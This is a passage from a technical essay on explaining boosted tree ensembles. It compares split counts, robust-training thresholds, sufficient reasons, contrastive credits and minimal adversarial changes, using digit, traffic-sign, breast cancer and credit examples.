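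The same can happen with a single pixel. Suppose a pixel is 0 in every image of a 2 and 1 in every image of a 6, except for one faint 6 where it is 0.02. A threshold of 0.01 classifies every image correctly, so normal training uses it, but changing the pixel by 0.3 can move every 2 across that threshold. A threshold of 0.5 gets the faint 6 wrong but still classifies all the other images correctly after such a change, so robust training uses it, and the pixel's split count is one in both cases.

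Andriushchenko and Hein found this kind of difference in their histograms of split thresholds. More than 80% of the pixel values in MNIST are exactly 0 or 1. In the normal digit ensembles, almost all the thresholds are very close to 0 or 1, while most of the robust thresholds are between 0.3 and 0.7. The adversarially trained ensembles have a similar distribution to the robust ones, but quite a few of their thresholds remain near 0 and 1. For stumps on digits 2 and 6, the exact robust method and the simpler bound produced nearly identical histograms.

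The range from 0.3 to 0.7 follows from the radius. Take a split that sends values below $b$ to the left and all others to the right. An example is sure to stay on the right only if its value is at least $b+\epsilon$. Since no value exceeds 1, this is impossible if $b$ is above $1-\epsilon$. Likewise, an example is sure to stay on the left only if its value is below $b-\epsilon$, which is impossible if $b$ is at or below $\epsilon$. If one side has no such examples, the adversary can send every example to the other side, and the split is worthless by itself. A useful robust threshold therefore satisfies

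$$\epsilon < b \le 1-\epsilon$$

A radius of 0.3 leaves 40% of the range available for thresholds on the digits, while a radius of 0.031 leaves 94% on the traffic signs. This weaker restriction may be why the normal and robust ensembles for traffic signs rely on similarly few pixels. On breast cancer, the robust ensemble has no threshold above 0.7, as the formula predicts.

A threshold inside this range can still be unsafe, as feature A's threshold of 0.5 was in the two-feature example.

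The adversarial images in the appendix show that changing pixels by 0.004, one step on a 256-level grey scale, is enough to flip the normal ensemble's prediction for some digits. For the robust ensemble, every change shown is slightly above 0.3 or larger. A map of split counts could still be identical for both ensembles, because it doesn't record thresholds. Counting splits separately for each range of thresholds would at least show that most of the normal ensemble's splits are next to 0 or 1.

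### A few pixels of a traffic sign

Split counts are more informative for the traffic signs, because they show which pixels the ensembles don't use. Andriushchenko and Hein point out that the ensembles classify the 100 and roadworks signs almost perfectly (the normal ensemble gets 0.9% of the test images wrong) while ignoring nearly the whole image. They argue that shifting the images by several pixels would completely ruin this performance, and that a good test result therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned important features.

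The argument is sound, because a split always tests the same position. If a split tests whether one pixel in the rim of the sign is red, and the image moves three pixels to the left, the split will test whatever was three pixels to the right. A convolutional neural network applies the same filters across the whole image, so small shifts affect it much less. But the appendix doesn't report a test with shifted images, so "completely ruin" is a prediction. The loss of accuracy would depend on how similar neighbouring pixels are. In a patch of uniform colour, a split might give the same result after a small shift.

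Ensemble size matters less for this finding than for the others, because a pixel that the ensemble never splits on has a share of zero whatever the total number of splits. A dark pixel on a heat map is weaker evidence than a count of zero, because it may have a few splits that are hard to see next to a pixel with hundreds. Reporting how many of the 3,072 features have a count of exactly zero would better show that an ensemble ignores nearly the whole image.

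The unused pixels may still be informative, since neighbouring pixels in a traffic sign are often the same colour and can mask each other. The counts show that the model depends on a few positions, but not that only those positions distinguish the signs.

Robust training doesn't fix this weakness. At a radius of 8/255, it protects against slight changes in the brightness or colour of every pixel. A shift can change a pixel at the edge of a sign from dark to white, which is far outside that radius. We therefore can't use the robust ensemble's error of 4.7% under attack to judge how well it handles shifted images. The second pair of signs is also a less striking example, since the ensembles misclassify about 14% to 16% of the unaltered images.

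### Which breast cancer data?

The breast cancer result has a problem of its own, because the feature names and the dataset's size don't match. There are two well-known Wisconsin datasets:

| | Original | Diagnostic |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 699 | 569 |
| Features | 9, plus a sample number | 30, from ten measurements |
| Typical features | clump thickness, uniformity of cell size, mitoses | radius, texture, area, compactness, concave points |

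The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes the smaller feature set in *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Original)* (1992) and the larger one in *Breast Cancer Wisconsin (Diagnostic)* (1995). Andriushchenko and Hein mention only feature names from the Diagnostic dataset, but they list 10 features, 546 training examples and 137 test examples, for a total of 683 examples.

Those numbers match a copy of the Original dataset in the format used by LIBSVM, a machine learning library. According to its catalogue entry, mldata's *breast-cancer* (2010), the copy has 683 examples because someone removed the 16 with missing values. It has ten features instead of nine because the first column holds the sample number. The README doesn't say where the data came from or how the plot got its labels, so the discrepancy remains unresolved.

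Until someone resolves it, the plot can support the claim that robust training changed which columns the ensemble used, but not the claim that it made the ensemble avoid texture or area. The names also shouldn't be compared with those in the experiments by Caraker and colleagues, who used the Diagnostic dataset with all 30 features.

### Later studies of robust trees

No later study seems to have repeated the three-way comparison of split counts. The closest is *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, which measures permutation importance instead. It compares ordinary ensembles with ensembles in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature must be far apart. Features whose values are mostly near 0 had some importance in the ordinary ensembles, while features with widely scattered values had more importance in the restricted ones.

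This agrees with the idea that robust models move away from features whose values are close together, but the restriction almost guarantees the result. At a radius of 0.015, two trees can't have thresholds on the same feature within 0.03 of each other. If nearly all of a feature's values lie between 0 and 0.03, only one tree can use the feature to separate them, however informative the feature is. The robust training of Andriushchenko and Hein has no such limit and can reuse a feature and threshold whenever that lowers the bound on the loss.

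The change in importance also came with a loss of accuracy. On two datasets, restricted ensembles of 101 trees had accuracies of 0.88 and 0.85, which were 0.10 and 0.09 lower than those of the ordinary ensembles. Their robustness was 0.10 higher on one dataset but only 0.01 higher on the other. On that dataset, the restricted ensemble's choice of features is therefore a poor guide to which features are robust.

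In their work on dividing features into blocks, Calzavara and colleagues count how many features make up 90% of a random forest's importance on each dataset. They use this number to describe the datasets, not to compare normal and robust models.

Other research has focused on training better robust trees. Demirören describes TREANT, which lets the user set a separate range of allowed changes for each feature, and several faster successors. These methods choose splits greedily, which Demirören notes can produce arbitrarily bad trees. A feature's low count in a greedily trained robust ensemble may therefore result from the greedy search rather than from the feature being weak.

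Exhaustive search could test this on a small scale. Demirören's method, RobTree, finds the best robust tree with two levels of splits, up to 100 times faster than an earlier exact method. If that tree splits on features that a greedy tree ignores, the greedy search caused the omission. A two-level tree has at most three splits, so this would only check the first few splits of a boosted ensemble.

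Demirören also proves that, for each feature, an optimal robust tree needs only thresholds at a training value plus the largest upward change, or at minus infinity. The proof moves the thresholds of an existing optimal tree without changing the feature that each split tests, so the split counts stay the same. A split with a threshold of minus infinity sends every example to the right, so it has no effect, but it still adds one to its feature's count.

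Repeating the original comparison should take fairly little work. The README links to the trained robust models and includes code for training all three kinds of ensemble and exporting them in a format XGBoost can read. Anyone with the exported models can count the splits in each tree, give the three ensembles the same number of trees, and record the thresholds along with the features. Several training runs on different samples of the data would then show whether the robust ensemble's heavier use of border pixels exceeds the ordinary variation between models.

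## What a split count says about a single decision

A split count is one number per feature for the whole model. It is the same for every input and has no sign, so it cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered a particular prediction. Total gain has the same limits. Explaining why a bank's model rejected one loan application requires a method that uses that application's data.

### Ten stumps against one

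For example, a model might have eleven stumps and two features that range from 0 to 1. Ten stumps test feature 1, at thresholds of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each adds 0.1 if the value is at or above its threshold and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. The last stump tests feature 2 at 0.5 and adds or subtracts 2 by the same rule. The model predicts the positive class if the total is above zero.

Feature 1 has ten of the eleven splits, a share of 91%. But its stumps together shift a prediction by at most 1 in either direction, while feature 2 always shifts it by 2, so feature 2 alone determines the sign of every prediction.

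Two inputs, P and Q, will serve for the rest of the section:

| Input | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.4 | +2 | +2.4 |
| Q | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.6 | −2 | −2.6 |

Feature 1 raises P's total and lowers Q's. Its split count is ten either way.

### Counting only the splits on the path

Counting only the splits that an input passes on its way to the leaves doesn't change the counts for stumps, because every input passes every split. P and Q both have path counts of ten and one.

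In deeper trees, path counts vary between inputs, but each test still counts as one, whether its outcome moved the prediction a lot or not at all. Path counts can also miss a feature that is enough by itself to determine the prediction. In the short fever tree from earlier, a healthy person's path includes only the test for fever, so cough has a path count of zero, even though having no cough is enough to keep the output at 0. In the longer fever-first tree, the same person's path includes a test for each symptom, although the absence of either one would have been enough.

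If a feature's path count is zero across all trees, changing that feature alone cannot change this prediction. This is a weaker guarantee than a zero count for the whole model, because the feature may start to matter once another one changes. For example, if the healthy person develops a fever, the output depends on the cough.

Measures that depend only on the structure of the trees are convenient because they need no error score. *Intervention in prediction measure* (Epifanio, 2017) proposes one for random forests, partly because there may be no clear way to score a forest that predicts several outcomes at once. But a count of the tests on a path doesn't show what the prediction would have been if a test had gone the other way.

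### Sufficient reasons

One way to answer that question is to look for feature values that guarantee the prediction, the idea behind Huang and Marques-Silva's objection to SHAP values. Write $c(x)$ for the predicted class of input $x$. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if

$$z_S = x_S \;\Rightarrow\; c(z) = c(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } z$$

Here $z_S = x_S$ means $z$ matches $x$ on the features in $S$. A sufficient reason is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were dropped. Much of the literature calls it an abductive explanation.

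A sufficient reason from which no feature can be dropped may not be the smallest one. Suppose a model predicts yes if A is true, or if B and C are both true, and in this case all three are true. Then A alone is a sufficient reason, and so is the pair B and C, but only A is the smallest.

*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* points out that a single tree already gives one explicit explanation for any input: the path that input takes through the tree. That path can contain more tests than the prediction needs, as the healthy person's case shows. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) therefore argues that even trees optimised for interpretability need explaining.

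For boosted trees, Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues (2022), in *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, work by deletion:

1. Fix every feature at the input's value.
2. Free one feature and ask a solver whether any values of the freed features would let another class win.
3. If no such values exist, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
4. Repeat for the remaining features.

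One pass is enough, because freeing more features can only give the other classes more chances to win. The result does depend on the order in which features are tried. In the example with A, B and C, trying to free A first leaves the pair B and C, while trying B first leaves A alone.

For P, the procedure frees feature 1, because the total cannot fall below 1 while feature 2 stays at 0.8. Freeing feature 2 as well would let the total fall to −3, so the procedure keeps it fixed. The sufficient reason is therefore feature 2 alone, and it leaves out feature 1, which has 91% of the splits.

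Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate the method with six small XGBoost trees that sort iris flowers into three species. Seven of the twelve splits use petal length, three use petal width and two use sepal width. For a flower with a petal length of 1.4 cm, that one value guarantees the prediction "setosa". Setosa scores 0.72 whatever the other measurements are, and no other species can score above 0.64.

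For other flowers, petal length alone may not guarantee the same trees' prediction. If the petal is 5 cm long and 2 cm wide and the sepal is 3 cm wide, the model predicts "virginica", but a narrower petal and sepal could change the prediction to "versicolor" even at the same petal length. Fixing petal length and either petal width or sepal width guarantees "virginica", so this flower has two sufficient reasons. The split counts are seven, three and two for both flowers.

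The computing time goes into the solver's check, which has to consider all the trees together because their outputs are added. Ignatiev and colleagues turn this check into a search for the largest lead a rival class could have. If that lead is negative, the guarantee holds. On 21 datasets, with 50 trees of depth 3 or 4 per class, finding a sufficient reason took 3.2 seconds on average on a laptop and 42 seconds at worst. An older solver averaged 16.7 seconds and once took almost 25 minutes.

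#### How strong the guarantee is

A sufficient reason protects the class but not the model's confidence in it. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measured the difference for XGBoost models on four datasets. For each explained input, they calculated the lowest probability that the model could give the predicted class while the features in the reason kept their values. These are the averages for 100 positive predictions per dataset:

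| Dataset | Features | Features in the reason | Probability for the input itself | Lowest probability the reason allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 10 | 3.5 | 84% | 59% |
| Adult | 14 | 4.9 | 87% | 58% |
| Mushroom | 22 | 3.3 | 99% | 62% |
| Spambase | 57 | 13.3 | 92% | 52% |

The reasons are fairly short, but most of them guarantee the class by only a small margin. Chagas and colleagues therefore let the user also require a minimum score. On Spambase, requiring three quarters of the input's own score raised the guaranteed probability to 89% and the average length of a reason to 19 features.

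Under the same demand, the explanation of P must include feature 1 again. Fixing only feature 2 guarantees a total of at least 1, while P's actual total is 2.4. If the user requires at least half of P's total, 1.2, the reason must include both features. The ten stumps on feature 1 affect the model's confidence in P's class but never change the class itself.

A reason that guarantees a higher probability doesn't have to include all the features of a weaker one. For one person in the Adult census data, the model gave the predicted class a probability of 98%. A reason with five features, including age and occupation, guaranteed a probability of only 51%, while another with six features guaranteed 89% without using age or occupation. Someone who treated the first reason as the only explanation would have told this person that age mattered.

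#### A faster version

Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Abductive Explanations for Boosted Trees*, avoid the slow search with "tree-specific" explanations. As in the tree-by-tree bound for robust training, they add up the worst leaf value each tree could reach when some features are free to vary. If the predicted class stays the same with this total, the guarantee holds. The calculation takes polynomial time. According to documentation from the French computer science laboratory CRIL, a tree-specific explanation may not be a sufficient reason in the strict sense, because it may include an unnecessary feature. Audemard and colleagues start from a tree-specific explanation and then remove any such features.

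### Contrast with another input

A rejected applicant may prefer to know what separates them from someone the bank accepted. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, answers this by subtraction. Write $v_m(x)$ for the output of tree $m$ for input $x$. The gap between two inputs is

$$F(y) - F(x) = \sum_m \bigl[v_m(y) - v_m(x)\bigr]$$

and every tree in which both inputs reach the same leaf contributes zero. In each remaining tree, Luzio finds the split where the two paths part and credits the whole difference to the feature it tests. Adding up the credits by feature gives a table whose rows sum exactly to the gap.

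The total rises by 5 from Q to P. Feature 2 gets credit for 4 of that, all from one tree. Feature 1 gets credit for the other 1, from the five trees with thresholds between 0.2 and 0.7. Its other five stumps add nothing to the change. Each credit gives the direction and size of a feature's contribution, which a split count does not.

Luzio's worked case comes from data on applications for home equity credit. The model has 300 trees of depth 4. It gave one rejected applicant a 15% chance of being a good risk, when approval required 50%, and gave an accepted applicant 73%. The gap is 2.734 in log-odds, the scale on which the trees' outputs add up:

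| Feature | Rejected | Accepted | Trees | Credit | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving balance, % of limit | 81 | 0 | 75 | +2.260 | +1.110 |
| Average account age, months | 38 | 74 | 14 | +0.182 | +0.291 |
| Age of oldest account, months | 85 | 160 | 16 | +0.197 | +0.081 |
| Instalment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 2 | +0.050 | +0.029 |
| Instalment balance, % of loan | missing | 84 | 11 | +0.045 | +0.013 |

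Counting would mislead even here. The instalment balance separates the applicants in eleven trees and the number of instalment loans in only two, but the number of loans receives slightly more credit.

The last column shows that a feature's credit can overstate the effect of changing that feature. Paying off the revolving balance would raise the model's score by 1.110, bringing the applicant's probability to about 35%, still a rejection. The balance's credit of 2.260 wrongly suggests that paying it off would be enough for approval.

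The fever tree shows why. In the fever-first tree, a healthy person and someone with both symptoms take different paths at the fever test, so fever gets all 80 points. In the cough-first tree, cough gets them. But giving the healthy person only a fever doesn't change either tree's prediction. The credit goes to whichever feature the tree tests first among those that separate the two inputs, so it depends on the tree's structure, as split counts do. Stumps don't have this problem because they have no later test to interfere.

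Luzio checked the sums on 2,060 queries and found errors no larger than 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Since the formula is an identity, this shows that the software adds correctly and that an auditor could repeat the addition without access to the model. It isn't evidence that the table helps people, and Luzio acknowledges that nobody has tested whether it does.

The method finds a suitable accepted applicant in 1.7 to 11.4 milliseconds. The answer depends on which applicant it finds, and some of the differences may be useless as advice. For example, an applicant can't make their oldest account six years older by next month. When Luzio excluded impossible changes on this dataset, the share of recommendations that would win approval fell from 97% to 65%.

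### The smallest change that flips the decision

One can also search for the nearest input with a different prediction, rather than borrow another person's values. Andriushchenko and Hein solve this problem exactly for stumps, measuring a change by the largest amount that any one feature moves. As the allowed change grows, the lowest total available to an adversary can drop only when a feature can reach another threshold. Their method sorts the distances from the input to all the thresholds, computes the lowest total just beyond each distance in turn, and stops at the first that flips the class. For $T$ stumps, this takes time proportional to at most $T^2 \log T$.

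The thresholds nearest to P are on feature 1, but crossing them never flips the class. The smallest change that flips it lowers feature 2 to just below 0.5, a distance of slightly more than 0.3.

By this measure, also moving feature 1 by 0.3 doesn't make the change any larger, so the method may report a change to both features even though changing feature 2 is enough. Someone who wants to change as few features as possible needs a different search. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) lists that search as easy for a single tree but NP-complete for an ensemble.

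Andriushchenko and Hein call these altered inputs "instance-based explanations". For robust models of handwritten digits, the changes fall where one would expect the strokes of the other digit, so they show something about the patterns the model uses. For normal models, the changes are often too small to see. They are still correct explanations, but mostly of how close the pixel values are to the thresholds. For deeper trees, Andriushchenko and Hein combine their random cube attack with a binary search over the radius, which finds a change that works but may miss a smaller one.

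### How much of the margin each feature can remove

Their formula for stumps also gives a score for each feature in a single decision. Let $y$ be the predicted class, −1 or 1, so that the margin $m = yF(x)$ is positive. As before, $g_j$ is the step function formed by all the stumps on feature $j$. The most that an adversary can remove from the margin by changing feature $j$ within the radius is

$$r_j(\epsilon) = y\,g_j(x_j) - \min_{|\delta_j| \le \epsilon} y\,g_j(x_j + \delta_j)$$

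This is never negative, since the adversary can leave the feature alone. Since the worst case for stumps separates by feature, the worst-case margin is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} yF(x+\delta) = m - \sum_j r_j(\epsilon)$$

The decision is therefore robust exactly when the amounts $r_j$ add up to less than $m$. For P, whose margin is 2.4:

| Radius | Through feature 1 | Through feature 2 | Sum | Robust? |
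|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | yes |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 | 4.8 | no |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4 | 5.4 | no |

At the two smaller radii, an adversary can use only feature 1, and changing it does not flip the decision. At 0.4, changing feature 2 alone is enough to flip it. The ranking therefore depends on the radius and on the input. If feature 2 were 0.55 instead of 0.8, an adversary could flip the decision with a radius of 0.1.

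We can also use the last row, where the radius covers the whole range, to find the smallest sufficient reason. We free the features in order from the smallest amount to the largest, and stop before the sum reaches the margin. Here we can free feature 1, because 1.4 is less than the margin of 2.4, but not feature 2 as well.

The split count gives only an upper limit on these amounts. Andriushchenko and Hein keep leaf values between −1 and 1, so crossing one threshold changes the output by at most 2, and a feature with three stumps can remove at most 6. How much it actually removes depends on the leaf values and on which thresholds are within reach.

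The calculation is fast. Checking robustness for 2,027 test images of the digits 1 and 5 and a model with 274 stumps took 0.14 seconds, compared with 38 seconds for a general-purpose solver.

#### Why deeper trees break the sum

With deeper trees, the effect of changing two features is no longer the sum of their separate effects. In the fever tree, that sum can be too small or too large. Suppose a clinic raises an alarm when the output is above 40. A healthy person's output is 0, which leaves a margin of 40. Changing either symptom alone leaves the output at 0, so the separate effects add up to zero and the decision looks robust. But changing both symptoms raises the output to 80 and sets off the alarm.

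Now take someone with both symptoms, and suppose other trees have raised the margin to 100. Removing either symptom lowers the margin by 80, and removing both also lowers it by 80, so the margin is still 20 and the decision doesn't change. Adding the two separate effects gives 160, which is more than the whole margin and makes the decision look fragile when it is safe.

The tree-by-tree bound avoids the first error because it considers all the features in a tree together, but it can still make safe decisions look fragile. How often that happens depends on the model. For the normal ensemble on digits 2 and 6, the bound puts the robust test error at 100%, while the exact figure is 89.6%. For a robust model of all ten digits, the bound gives 15.8% and the exact figure is 12.5%. Computing the bound for that model took 4.6 seconds for the whole test set, while the exact search took five and a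 half days.

### Are boosted trees transparent?

Andriushchenko and Hein present transparency as an advantage of boosted trees over neural networks, because people can inspect the learned rules directly. The case is strongest for stumps. Their exact robust model for breast cancer has two stumps and fits in two lines of text. Larger ensembles of stumps are also readable. For example, 300 stumps on ten features reduce to one graph per feature, and anyone can work out a decision by reading a number from each graph and adding the ten numbers.

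Inspection has also been useful with deeper trees, where it exposed the fragile thresholds of the normal digit models and the few pixels the traffic-sign models rely on. But both findings describe a whole model, and the claim that inspection is useful is harder to defend for single decisions.

In a traffic-sign ensemble with 148 trees of depth 4, a single decision passes through as many as 592 splits and adds up 148 leaf values. A patient person could check that sum, but working out what would change it is harder, because the trees no longer reduce to one graph per feature. Trees of depth 4 can combine four features at a time. Even trees of depth 2, which can combine any two, allow 45 possible pairs for ten features and 306,936 for the 784 pixels of a digit image.

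Bassan and colleagues make this precise by analyzing how hard explanations are to compute. For a single tree, it is quick to check whether a set of features is sufficient to determine the prediction, and to find the fewest features that must change to alter it. Only finding the smallest sufficient set is hard. For an ensemble, all three tasks are intractable in general, even if every tree is small, because the difficulty comes from adding up the trees' outputs.

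Reducing the number of trees helps, because the known algorithms may have to consider every combination of leaves, one from each tree. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations, while 148 such trees have about 10¹⁷⁸. These are worst cases, but the solver of Ignatiev and colleagues usually needed only seconds for models with 50 trees per class. As Bassan and colleagues point out, being easy to compute is also different from being easy for people to understand.

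They advise preferring a few deep trees to many shallow ones. Stumps, which are trees with a single split, are an exception because the margin formula handles hundreds of them exactly and quickly. A bank that must explain each rejection could therefore use either a handful of trees or stumps, and would need to check how much accuracy it would lose.
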